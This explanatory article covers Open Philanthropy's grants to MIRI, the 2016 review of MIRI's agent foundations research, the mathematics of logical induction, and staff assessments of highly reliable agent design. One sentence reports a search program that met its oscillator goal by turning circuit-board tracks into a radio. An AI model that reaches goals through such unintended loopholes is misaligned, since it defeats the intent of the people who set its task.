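# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017–2020, and the reasons given for them

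## The funder, the institute and the $500,000 grant of 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that for many years worked on the theory of how to build advanced artificial intelligence safely. Between 2016 and 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it four grants. The first, of $500,000, came in August 2016 with a long public statement of doubts about MIRI's research. The next three were $3.75 million in 2017, $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. The foundation published less about its reasons as the sums grew, and outsiders have disagreed about whether it changed its mind and, if so, why.

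### The foundation and how it gives

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), after the first MIRI grant and before the others. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Other donors now use its advice too, but most of the money has come from Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported having helped the two give over $4 billion, compared with a little over $100 million from all other donors in 2024. The four MIRI grants are a tiny part of the more than $8 billion in grants that Coefficient Giving now counts since 2014, but they were large for MIRI, which ran on about $2 million a year in 2016.

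A staff member called the grant investigator, usually the program officer for the field, leads the work on each grant. According to Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, the investigator first gathers basic information and asks colleagues for permission to express "strong interest", so that a charity does not spend weeks making the case for a grant that nobody intends to fund. The investigator then settles the details and seeks final signoff from senior staff. Open Philanthropy does not ask for long proposals, and its own staff write the public grant writeup, which gives the size of the grant, the reasons for it and the doubts about it. By March 2017, according to Toner, the foundation had stopped writing in detail about every grant, though it was still more likely to do so for large or controversial ones.

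Open Philanthropy technically recommends grants rather than making them. From mid-2015, most of the money was in a donor-advised fund, an account at another organization that makes the final decision on each payment. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the public record of the 2016 award, lists its purpose as general support. Candid, an information service for nonprofits, defines that as money for an organization's work as a whole, not for a specific project. MIRI could therefore spend the grant on any researcher, on rent, or on the research that Open Philanthropy doubted.

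Four months before the grant, Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's executive director, explained the reasoning behind such bets in *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016). He wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the good a project would do in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome and added up. The essay compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky counted them as equally promising because the second would also prevent 500 deaths in expectation (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500).

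Karnofsky expected most long shots to fail, but thought that a funder guided by expected value would often choose them anyway, because a few enormous successes could outweigh many failures. His evidence was mostly historical, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of crop research before the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that these might be lucky exceptions, and did not settle how many projects had failed for each success.

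Several working rules followed. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence in advance or defer to expert opinion, although Karnofsky thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed with a bet. It also would not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because staff who are thinking about the public write-up may avoid grants that are hard to explain. Karnofsky wanted few people making each decision, because a compromise among many is usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. Grants should go to people with unusual ideas, with few or no conditions. Karnofsky also warned that the case for a grant could become hard to separate from friendships, since many of the staff, Karnofsky included, belonged socially to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the same community.

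This reasoning can support a grant like the one to MIRI, but it isn't enough to justify one, because it applies to any long shot with a large enough potential benefit. A funder still has to judge whether the chance of success is one in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and that was the hard part of evaluating MIRI.

### MIRI and agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, its original goal was to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned to that problem. For several years it mostly wrote for the public, built a community of interested readers and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. It then sold or handed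 over nearly everything except research. Singularity University took over the Summit in December 2012, and a sister organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the institute's rationality training. MIRI (2013) announced the new name and "a singular focus on research" in January 2013.

The research was called agent foundations. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the foundations are the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, named three challenges: building a system that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals that are good for people, and making sure the system helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Work on the first, called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), supplied the most problems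 that MIRI thought it could attack immediately. Soares and Fallenstein compared the task to computer chess. No machine can search every possible game, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described how an idealized player would search the tree of moves, and programmers could then look for shortcuts that approximated this search. HRAD researchers wanted a comparable description of reasoning and decision-making in general, complete and principled, even if no computer could ever run it. Without one, they thought, people would have to rely on tests alone, which can mislead. In one experiment, a search program meant to make an oscillator turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

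One of the missing pieces is a theory of logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how a machine is built also knows what it will do. But a person with the full plans of a Rube Goldberg machine may still not know which chute the ball will leave by, because working it out takes too long. A theory of logical uncertainty would give a sound way to assign probabilities in that position. Another missing piece is a theory of how to make decisions. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other although both do better if both cooperate, against an exact copy of itself. The copy will do whatever the program does, so the program should cooperate. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and therefore recommends betrayal. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that gets such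 cases right, and they showed that difficulties soon arise. For example, it is unclear whether the opponent still counts as a copy if it was written in another programming language, or if it makes the same move only 98% of the time.

### The verdict

Open Philanthropy put considerable effort into evaluating its first grant to MIRI. Nick Beckstead, its program officer for scientific research, was the main investigator. MIRI chose five recent papers and results on HRAD for review. The review involved seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers (outside AI researchers whom the foundation consulted on the quality and relevance of research): Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, who later published a fuller assessment, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Staff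 and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agent foundations agenda so far. It also concluded, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research the foundation would consider supporting. Some advisers thought that versions of the agenda could be of significant value if MIRI pursued them well. The advisers judged the output they had reviewed to be roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

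The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Someone who thought in 2016 that such AI was many decades off, or would come from some other technique, therefore had less reason to dismiss MIRI's research than someone who expected deep learning to produce it soon.

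MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence against the work. The defense is awkward, though, because it also leaves a funder with very little evidence for judging the work, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it had found no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having. MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' points generally reasonable, or at least said that settling them would take a longer conversation. But it rated two of the criticized papers more highly than the reviewers had, because they had led to a stronger, then unpublished result, logical induction. It also told its supporters that the grant was not a full endorsement.

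### Why $500,000, and why anything

Open Philanthropy had considered giving much more, about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers and stop putting fundraising first. It decided against this mainly because of its reservations about agent foundations. It wrote that a case could be made for anything from $0 to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It meant $500,000 a year to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to cover its full needs. The amount was also about what it expected to give the better academic groups in the field, though not the very best, but it added that it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs.

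Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons for making the grant concerned the chance that its assessment of MIRI's research was wrong or would soon be out of date. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about it. If the work was better than it looked, the money would matter a great deal, because conventional funders were unlikely to supply it. MIRI had been doing research full-time only since 2013, and most of its researchers were fairly new. In May 2016 it had announced a second agenda, on the safety of systems descended from current machine learning, which Open Philanthropy had not properly reviewed because there was hardly any work to review. Open Philanthropy thought the new agenda might lead to better research, but considered it equally possible that MIRI would have no particular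 advantage in an area where others were already working.

The foundation also valued MIRI's distinctive views. MIRI gave an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents and was pessimistic about finding general safety measures that would hold up. Open Philanthropy thought it healthy for some people in the field to concentrate on how the standard approaches could go wrong. It expected the grant to increase the number of thoughtful safety researchers, mostly without drawing them away from places where they might do more good, such as the leading AI laboratories.

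Other reasons had little to do with the quality of MIRI's current research on agent foundations. MIRI had been writing about the value alignment problem, that of getting a powerful machine to pursue what people actually want, since at least 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. The advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI should receive some support in recognition of that. It had inspired or helped a number of other researchers and had given early backing to two organizations that Open Philanthropy later funded, which suggested that it might do more good in ways hard to foresee. It shared the foundation's values, especially on effective altruism, and could use money immediately. Its senior staff had also spent a great deal of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy felt that it owed them something for this, though far less than the full amount. Together these reasons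 make a respectable case for a modest grant.

Open Philanthropy also had reservations about MIRI beyond its doubts about the research. MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and Open Philanthropy believed this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with MIRI. MIRI also had little contact with academia and, except for one recent hire, almost no hands-on experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy had a hunch that safety research would go best in close contact with cutting-edge machine learning.

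### The terms for renewal

Open Philanthropy saw a "strong chance" that it would renew the grant after a year, and it named no test that MIRI would have to pass first. The test was for later. Two years on, the foundation expected to make a deeper reassessment, and to renew at that point it would "likely need to see" one or more of three things:

- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of the research it had reviewed;
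- impressive results from the newer machine learning agenda;
- new positive impact of some other kind.

Open Philanthropy joined the three with "and/or", so any one of them could be enough, and the last is broad enough to cover almost anything useful that MIRI might do. Elsewhere in the same writeup it was stricter, saying it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable. On that wording, useful work of other kinds would probably not have been enough for renewal. Open Philanthropy also said it would probably give more if a convincing argument for the relevance and technical quality of the research emerged over the next few years.

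## Logical induction, the result behind the 2017 grant

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It was one of the five items MIRI submitted to the 2016 review, but the review could take little account of it. MIRI had not written up the result and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential while the foundation was commissioning outside reviews, so no outside academic assessed it. Only Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano, who heard the result presented in person, reviewed it. Open Philanthropy expected to remain quite uncertain about it until there was a paper to study. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) appeared that September, and a favorable anonymous review of the paper became part of the case for the 2017 grant.

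### What ordinary probability theory leaves out

The 87,653rd digit of pi raises the same difficulty as the Rube Goldberg machine. A person could work out the digit with enough time, but may reasonably be unsure of it until then. Ordinary probability theory does not allow that doubt. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If the digit is a 7, then B is a theorem of arithmetic, and in standard logic every statement implies every theorem. So A implies B, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating the digit. In effect, the theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

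Mathematicians don't know every logical consequence of what they believe, but they have sensible doubts and revise them. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which the bound did not prove. Probability theory gives no guidance on how much more confident they should have been. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. Probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, and several later writers, Christiano among them, proposed relaxing this law until someone has proved the implication. That removes the absurd requirement to recognize every implication immediately, but it doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before a proof is found.

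Garrabrant and colleagues started from a traditional argument about betting. If a person's probabilities break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that each look fair to the person but together lose money whatever happens. Nobody can pass a literal version of this test, because a bookmaker who knows even one theorem that the person doesn't can always take their money. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited the bookmaker, requiring only that no betting strategy a computer can work out reasonably quickly can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one.

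### The market and the criterion

The formal version is an imaginary market that opens every day, forever. Every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities, so a price of $0.75 means the reasoner considers the sentence 75% likely to be true.

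Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the consequences of some chosen axioms and adds to a list of proved sentences each day. In the paper's standard example, the list on day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. A lazy reasoner could price every sentence at 0 and raise the price to 1 when a proof arrived. Every theorem would eventually have the right price, but that reasoner's prices would be useless until then. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted good prices well before the proofs arrived.

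A trader is a program that produces a daily strategy, which is a rule that turns the prices up to and including that day's into orders to buy and sell. The program must be efficient, meaning that the time it needs for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in what it buys or sells.

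Judging whether a trader is beating the market requires valuing its shares in sentences that nobody has settled. For each day *n*, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the prover's list true. They call each such assignment a world, and work out what the trader's cash and shares would be worth in it. A trader exploits the market if these values, over every day and every world still possible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that it risks only a fixed sum while its possible winnings grow without limit.

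The worlds are needed because, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid out only when a proof arrived would put a price on whether a sentence is provable, and some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. Suppose the prover will one day prove "A or B" but can never prove either sentence on its own. A trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though neither sentence will ever be proved.

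The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Any computable sequence of prices that meets this condition is a logical inductor.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all its inputs. Sentence *n* states that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 when given the number *n*. Each sentence is quick to write down, and the prover can establish it by running the program, but that may take far more than *n* days. Suppose also that the market keeps the price of each new sentence at 0.40 until the proof arrives.

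A trader can buy one share of the first sentence for $0.40, which is the most it can lose. It then waits until the prover has established the sentence. The share is now worth $1 in every remaining world, so the trader is $0.60 ahead. It buys a share of the newest sentence and waits again. After ten rounds it has gained $6, and after a thousand rounds $600, and it could never have been down more than $0.40. It therefore exploits the market, so a market with these prices is not a logical inductor.

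The waiting is essential. Suppose another trader buys a share every day without waiting, and after 1,000 days the prover has established only 30 of the 1,000 sentences. The trader has gained $18 on those 30 (30 × $0.60). But as far as anyone has proved, the other 970 could all be false, in which case it has lost $388 on them (970 × $0.40) and is down $370 overall. If the proofs take longer and longer to arrive, this possible loss has no limit, so the trader does not count as exploiting the market even though every sentence it bought is true.

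The patient trader beats a price of 0.99 as well as one of 0.40, gaining a cent a round, even if the price only falls back to 0.99 from time to time. The trader stops winning only if the price of sentence *n* on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. This must happen even if the proof of sentence *n* takes 2ⁿ days to arrive, so the prices must rise before the proofs arrive, with an ever longer gap between the two. The same holds for any series of theorems that an efficient program can write out. Garrabrant and colleagues compared the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new formulas after checking enough of his earlier unproved ones, even if the proofs were beyond him.

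### How the algorithm sets the prices

The paper's main theorem is that a computer can produce such prices, whatever theorem prover it starts from. The proof gives the algorithm.

The construction begins with a single trader and looks for prices at which that trader cannot profit. It uses a rule that raises the price of everything the trader would buy and lowers the price of everything it would sell, keeping each price between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. The algorithm approximates these prices by trying one set after another until the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*. The trader's total gain therefore stays below $1 however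 many days pass, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never reaches 1.

This step would fail without the rule about continuity. A sentence can refer to its own price, as in "Today's price for this sentence is below 0.50." A trader should buy if the price is below 0.50, because the sentence is then true, and sell if the price is 0.50 or more, because it is then false. If the trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50, there would be no price at which it stopped trading. The rule makes it change its orders gradually, so there must be a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

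A logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders, though, so the algorithm merges them into one. It lists every efficient trader by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit and stopping the program when the time is up. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that might overspend it. Then it adds the traders' orders together, giving trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so traders further down the list and larger budgets count for less. Only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*, which keeps the calculation finite. With these weights, the merged trader can lose no more than $2 across all the budgets. If any one trader could win without limit, the merged trader would too, because a fixed fraction of unlimited winnings is still unlimited.

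Each day, the algorithm works out the merged trader's strategy and sets prices to limit its gains. The merged trader gains less than $1 over all time, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

### What the criterion guarantees

The proofs of the main properties mostly follow the pattern of the example. If the prices lacked a given property, some efficient trader could make money from the defect forever.

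Every price eventually settles, because a trader could profit from one that kept swinging by buying low and selling high. The settled prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences the axioms neither prove nor refute.

The more striking properties concern prices that have not yet settled. If no efficient method can predict certain very distant digits of pi, the price of the claim that such a digit is a 7 approaches 0.10 and stays near there until the calculation is done. Prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences whose truth is still unknown. In the example above, the program must print exactly one of 0, 1 and 2, so the prices of the three corresponding claims come to add up to about 1 long before anyone can run the program to see which is true.

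A logical inductor can also assign sensible probabilities to statements about itself, which had long been a problem for logicians. If the self-referring sentence above uses 0.80 instead of 0.50, its price converges to 0.80, and no efficient trader can predict whether it will be slightly above or below. Today's price for a sentence also comes to match the market's expectation of its later price. Given that the later price will be above 0.95, today's probability of the sentence is roughly 0.95 or higher. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out the strict version of this self-trust, because a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Logical induction achieves a weaker version by using probabilities and allowing slight imprecision. This was close to the center of MIRI's agenda, since highly reliable agent design was partly a search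 for systems that could reason reliably about themselves.

A reviewer could most admire how many desirable properties follow from the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed the criterion to secure only two of them, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that nobody can run a Dutch book against them in practice. Ten more followed. Ordinary probability theory owes much of its appeal to the same feature, since all its laws follow from a single condition about betting.

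### The limits

All of this holds only in the long run. One could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor, because bad prices on a finite number of days never give a trader unlimited winnings. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about prices on any particular day. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. If a program could calculate, for any sentence and any figure below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999, the day after which the sentence's price must stay above that figure if it is a theorem, one could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by watching its price. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can determine this for every sentence.

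The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it searches through possible prices by brute force against an ever larger number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm cannot choose which questions are worth thinking about, which a reasoner with limited time has to do. They were also unsure whether it gives good answers about what would follow if something false were true. This matters for MIRI's work on decision theory. A program facing an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma has to work out what would happen if it cooperated, even when its own code determines that it will defect.

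Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. One of the 17 properties is that a reasoner should approach certainty about a true general law as it sees more examples, and no computable method can combine this with probabilities that are consistent in the limit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) found a similar conflict in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, showing that probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic cannot be computable under several natural sets of conditions. A logical inductor avoids this conflict because only its daily prices have to be computable, and those prices need to obey the laws of probability only in the limit.

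Theorists have continued to draw on the result. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts it with a deductive approach, which estimates a mathematical quantity from arguments about that quantity. A logical inductor instead gives more weight to strategies that have done well so far. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, discusses it in connection with programs that cooperate only if they can prove something about each other. Such a program either finds its proof in the time allowed or does not, and logical induction is one way to assign an intermediate probability. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), on an idealized method of prediction, also cites the result.

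### Publication, quality and relevance

The full paper is a preprint of more than 120 pages, about 50 of which are appendices containing mostly proofs. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared at TARK, a conference on theoretical aspects of rationality and knowledge. It states the criterion and the main theorems but omits the algorithm and the full proofs for lack of space, so anyone who wants to check the result needs the preprint. In 2018, critics' complaints included the lack of a journal publication.

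Christiano was unusually well qualified to judge the unwritten result in 2016, but he was hardly detached from it. He had written a report for MIRI on the same problem in 2014, and he is among those thanked in the 2017 paper for comments and discussions. Open Philanthropy had favored recent work in its review partly because Christiano might have collaborated on some of MIRI's older papers.

In that review, Open Philanthropy had asked how much progress MIRI had made on agent foundations and, separately, how relevant the agenda was to reducing the risks of advanced AI. Logical induction bears directly on the first question. Reviewers had found most of the submitted work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One of those papers, *Inductive Coherence*, proposed a standard for probabilities that fall short of full consistency, and every logical inductor meets that standard and goes well beyond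 it. The result gave anyone who had doubted that MIRI's researchers could produce strong mathematics good reason to reconsider.

The case for relevance is much less direct. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compared their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but whose basic idea, consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones, is now common in machine learning. They hoped that logical induction would supply similar ideas, and that engineers could build reliable AI systems more easily if they could relate their shortcuts to an ideal method known to behave well. That may be right, but it is a prediction about later research that none of the paper's theorems supports.

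Open Philanthropy's advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems of agent foundations would be crucial for reducing the risks. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to reach, and a strong theorem should have made them more hopeful. But an adviser who expected deep learning to produce transformative AI within 20 years, and thought such solutions would be of no use in that case, could accept every proof in the paper and still see no use for them.

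## How Open Philanthropy's staff weighed MIRI between the two grants

Open Philanthropy chose the size of its first grant partly as a signal, and some of MIRI's other donors may have read it as one. In September 2016 MIRI began its yearly fundraiser with a target of $750,000. Four days before the end it had raised about $384,000, which Nate Soares, its executive director, estimated was 35 to 60% of what past years suggested. Soares thought donors might be leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy, or might believe the foundation wanted them to give less. The fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, and later gifts covered the rest of the target. MIRI also hoped to expand its research staff from seven to between 13 and 17 (MIRI 2016). Over the next year Open Philanthropy's staff had to decide whether to help pay for this expansion.

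Open Philanthropy's staff did not yet have a clear account of why they and MIRI disagreed. Soares thought much of the disagreement came from mathematical intuitions that neither side could state precisely. He had expected less disagreement with Daniel Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before and knew alignment research well. Early on, Dewey had asked what specific failure an AI system would show if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer such questions directly, although MIRI mostly did not choose its problems by identifying specific failures. When Dewey wrote up what he had gathered so far, Soares discovered that they had misunderstood each other on many points. Soares took the blame and expected better explanations to raise Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's work.

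Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI, thought weak research was a more likely explanation. He argued that MIRI could hardly have expected a fairer review, since both Dewey and Paul Christiano had worked with it before. Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favorable. Lewis later conceded, and the money went to MIRI.

### Advice to individual donors

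In December 2016 Open Philanthropy published its staff's giving suggestions for individual donors. The staff considered these reasonably strong options but did not mean them as outright recommendations. Dewey and Nick Beckstead, the main investigator of the 2016 grant, both suggested MIRI, which soon listed their comments among its external endorsements.

Dewey mostly repeated reasons from the 2016 writeup, but he ranked them by importance, from MIRI's readiness to use money down to the hope that its research would improve.

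He added reasons of his own. He knew of no other organization so fully focused on global catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He thought MIRI was unusually good at focusing on whatever it believed would be most effective, and he valued this even though he disagreed with its judgment. He also wanted donors to make up their own minds about MIRI rather than treat Open Philanthropy's grant as decisive evidence. He expected the foundation to give the same amount the next year and probably a larger or smaller amount in two years.

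Beckstead was keener, and ranked MIRI first among organizations working on AI risk. He put it ahead of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he had once worked, because MIRI seemed shorter of money. He also said the foundation was debating internally how cautious to be with grants to groups like these. He tended to favor larger grants than the other decision-makers did, and thought this difference was largely why such groups still had funding gaps. So it seems that Beckstead, who led the 2016 investigation, would have given MIRI more than $500,000.

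Christiano and Shulman had both told Beckstead that the grant should have been larger. He trusted them a lot on this subject, though he noted that both had connections to MIRI. Other people he trusted were very unenthusiastic, and he warned readers that these people would probably say less in public. Still, two well-informed supporters were enough to make him want to allow for the possibility that they were right. He also understood that MIRI had at least a couple of promising researchers whom it could not afford to hire on trial.

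Beckstead's last reason was that his views on AI risk had moved closer to Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and he would not have been very surprised if they kept moving that way. He regarded extra money for MIRI as an appropriate response to a change of mind he could partly foresee. Someone who expects to be more confident of a claim next year already has reason to be more confident of it today. But Beckstead had said only that further movement would not be very surprising, which is weaker than expecting it, so this principle supports only a small adjustment.

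These reasons were meant for individual donors, and the ones Beckstead added do not appear in the 2016 grant writeup. He put his own donation that year into a fund he ran with an anonymous partner, according to GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2016* (2016). Helen Toner, a colleague, had entered a lottery whose winner would direct everyone's donations, and listed MIRI among the groups she would consider if she won.

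### Dewey's two estimates

In July 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, posted a much fuller assessment of HRAD. MIRI's *August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to the post and to Soares's comments on it. Colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI staff had already read a draft, and many of them disagreed with parts of it, sometimes in opposite directions. Dewey chose to post an imperfect version that outsiders could correct rather than keep revising. He thought it very likely that some of it was wrong, but did not know which parts. His figures are his own rough estimates, and he put question marks after some of them.

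He agreed with much of MIRI's starting point. He thought that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI system could be catastrophic. But he doubted whether HRAD would help the people who built the first such systems.

Dewey first considered a scenario in which HRAD was highly mature and researchers had done relatively little other work on alignment. He thought there was about a 20% chance that HRAD would then significantly help them build aligned systems by the time anyone could build advanced AI.

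This figure was not higher partly because he doubted that HRAD would apply to early advanced systems. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that it would. He knew of no case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix a real AI system or design a safer one, and he thought that if such descriptions were going to work for advanced AI, some should already work for today's systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that they drew inspiration from AIXI, an idealized agent based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, but MIRI claimed that HRAD would do much more than inspire researchers. Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like today's.

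The other was that few AI researchers strongly supported HRAD. MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style, so the lack of support might have had little to do with the quality of its ideas. Dewey thought this was only part of the explanation. The outside reviewers had generally described MIRI's papers accurately, and some had found one paper impressive, so they probably weren't dismissing the work for its style. He gave more weight to the technical advisers, who took alignment seriously and whose reasons he knew much better.

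Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He recognized that AI researchers might likewise be overlooking good work on HRAD. But his confidence in the decision theory came mostly from a very small number of philosophers who had examined it seriously, and he knew of no similar group of AI researchers who had examined HRAD as seriously and been convinced.

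Dewey's credence in HRAD fell to about 10% once he took other alignment research into account. The alternative he found most promising was training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. A system that learned this well could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. Dewey had perhaps 75% credence that this kind of research was more promising than HRAD, and he thought HRAD would add little if it succeeded.

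Dewey thought the 10% figure was the one that mattered for decisions. Other research was going ahead anyway, much of it with the foundation's own money. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky put the foundation's 2016 AI risk grants at about $11 million. More than half of that went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, and less than 5% went to MIRI.

Dewey cut the 20% by less than the 75% might seem to call for, and he had a reason to. Some parts of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might prove necessary to make learned reasoning reliable, and then both lines of research would be needed. He did not calculate as if HRAD mattered only when the alternative failed and the two outcomes were unrelated. On those assumptions, HRAD would matter in a quarter of the cases where it could otherwise have helped, and 20% would become 5%.

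Readers of the post objected that the comparison was unfair to MIRI. Far fewer people had examined Christiano's approach, they argued, so it might look better only because nobody had yet found its faults. One reader also pointed out that all four technical advisers had a background in machine learning or now favored an approach based on it. Dewey thought the first objection had some merit but replied that he had found Christiano's reasons much easier to understand than MIRI's.

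### Why the estimate did not go lower

Dewey would have given HRAD a lower credence if he had relied only on his own view of the arguments. MIRI's researchers were much more optimistic. He considered them thoughtful, very dedicated to the problem, and good at thinking about existential risk from AI (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), and he believed they shared the foundation's values. He thought it would be a mistake to put a very low credence, such as 1%, on their views being closer to the truth than his.

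This kind of deference sets a minimum. The overall chance that HRAD helps is the sum of two parts:

(chance MIRI is right × chance HRAD helps if so) + (chance MIRI is wrong × chance HRAD helps if so)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that HRAD has an 80% chance of helping if MIRI's view is right and no chance if it is wrong. A person who gives MIRI's view a 10% chance of being right must then give HRAD an 8% chance of helping (0.10 × 0.80). Further arguments that HRAD would be useless if MIRI were wrong cannot lower this figure, because the calculation already assumes that. The figure can fall only if the person becomes more confident that MIRI is wrong or less confident that HRAD would help if MIRI were right.

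Dewey had to rely on his judgment of MIRI's researchers partly because he could not fully reconstruct their reasoning. Conversations with MIRI had often left him without clearly stated reasons for its view. He had about five years of these conversations to draw on, along with reports from others he trusted and a large amount of public writing. The easiest part of this record to cite was MIRI's early writing on the risks of AI, which Open Philanthropy had already credited in 2016.

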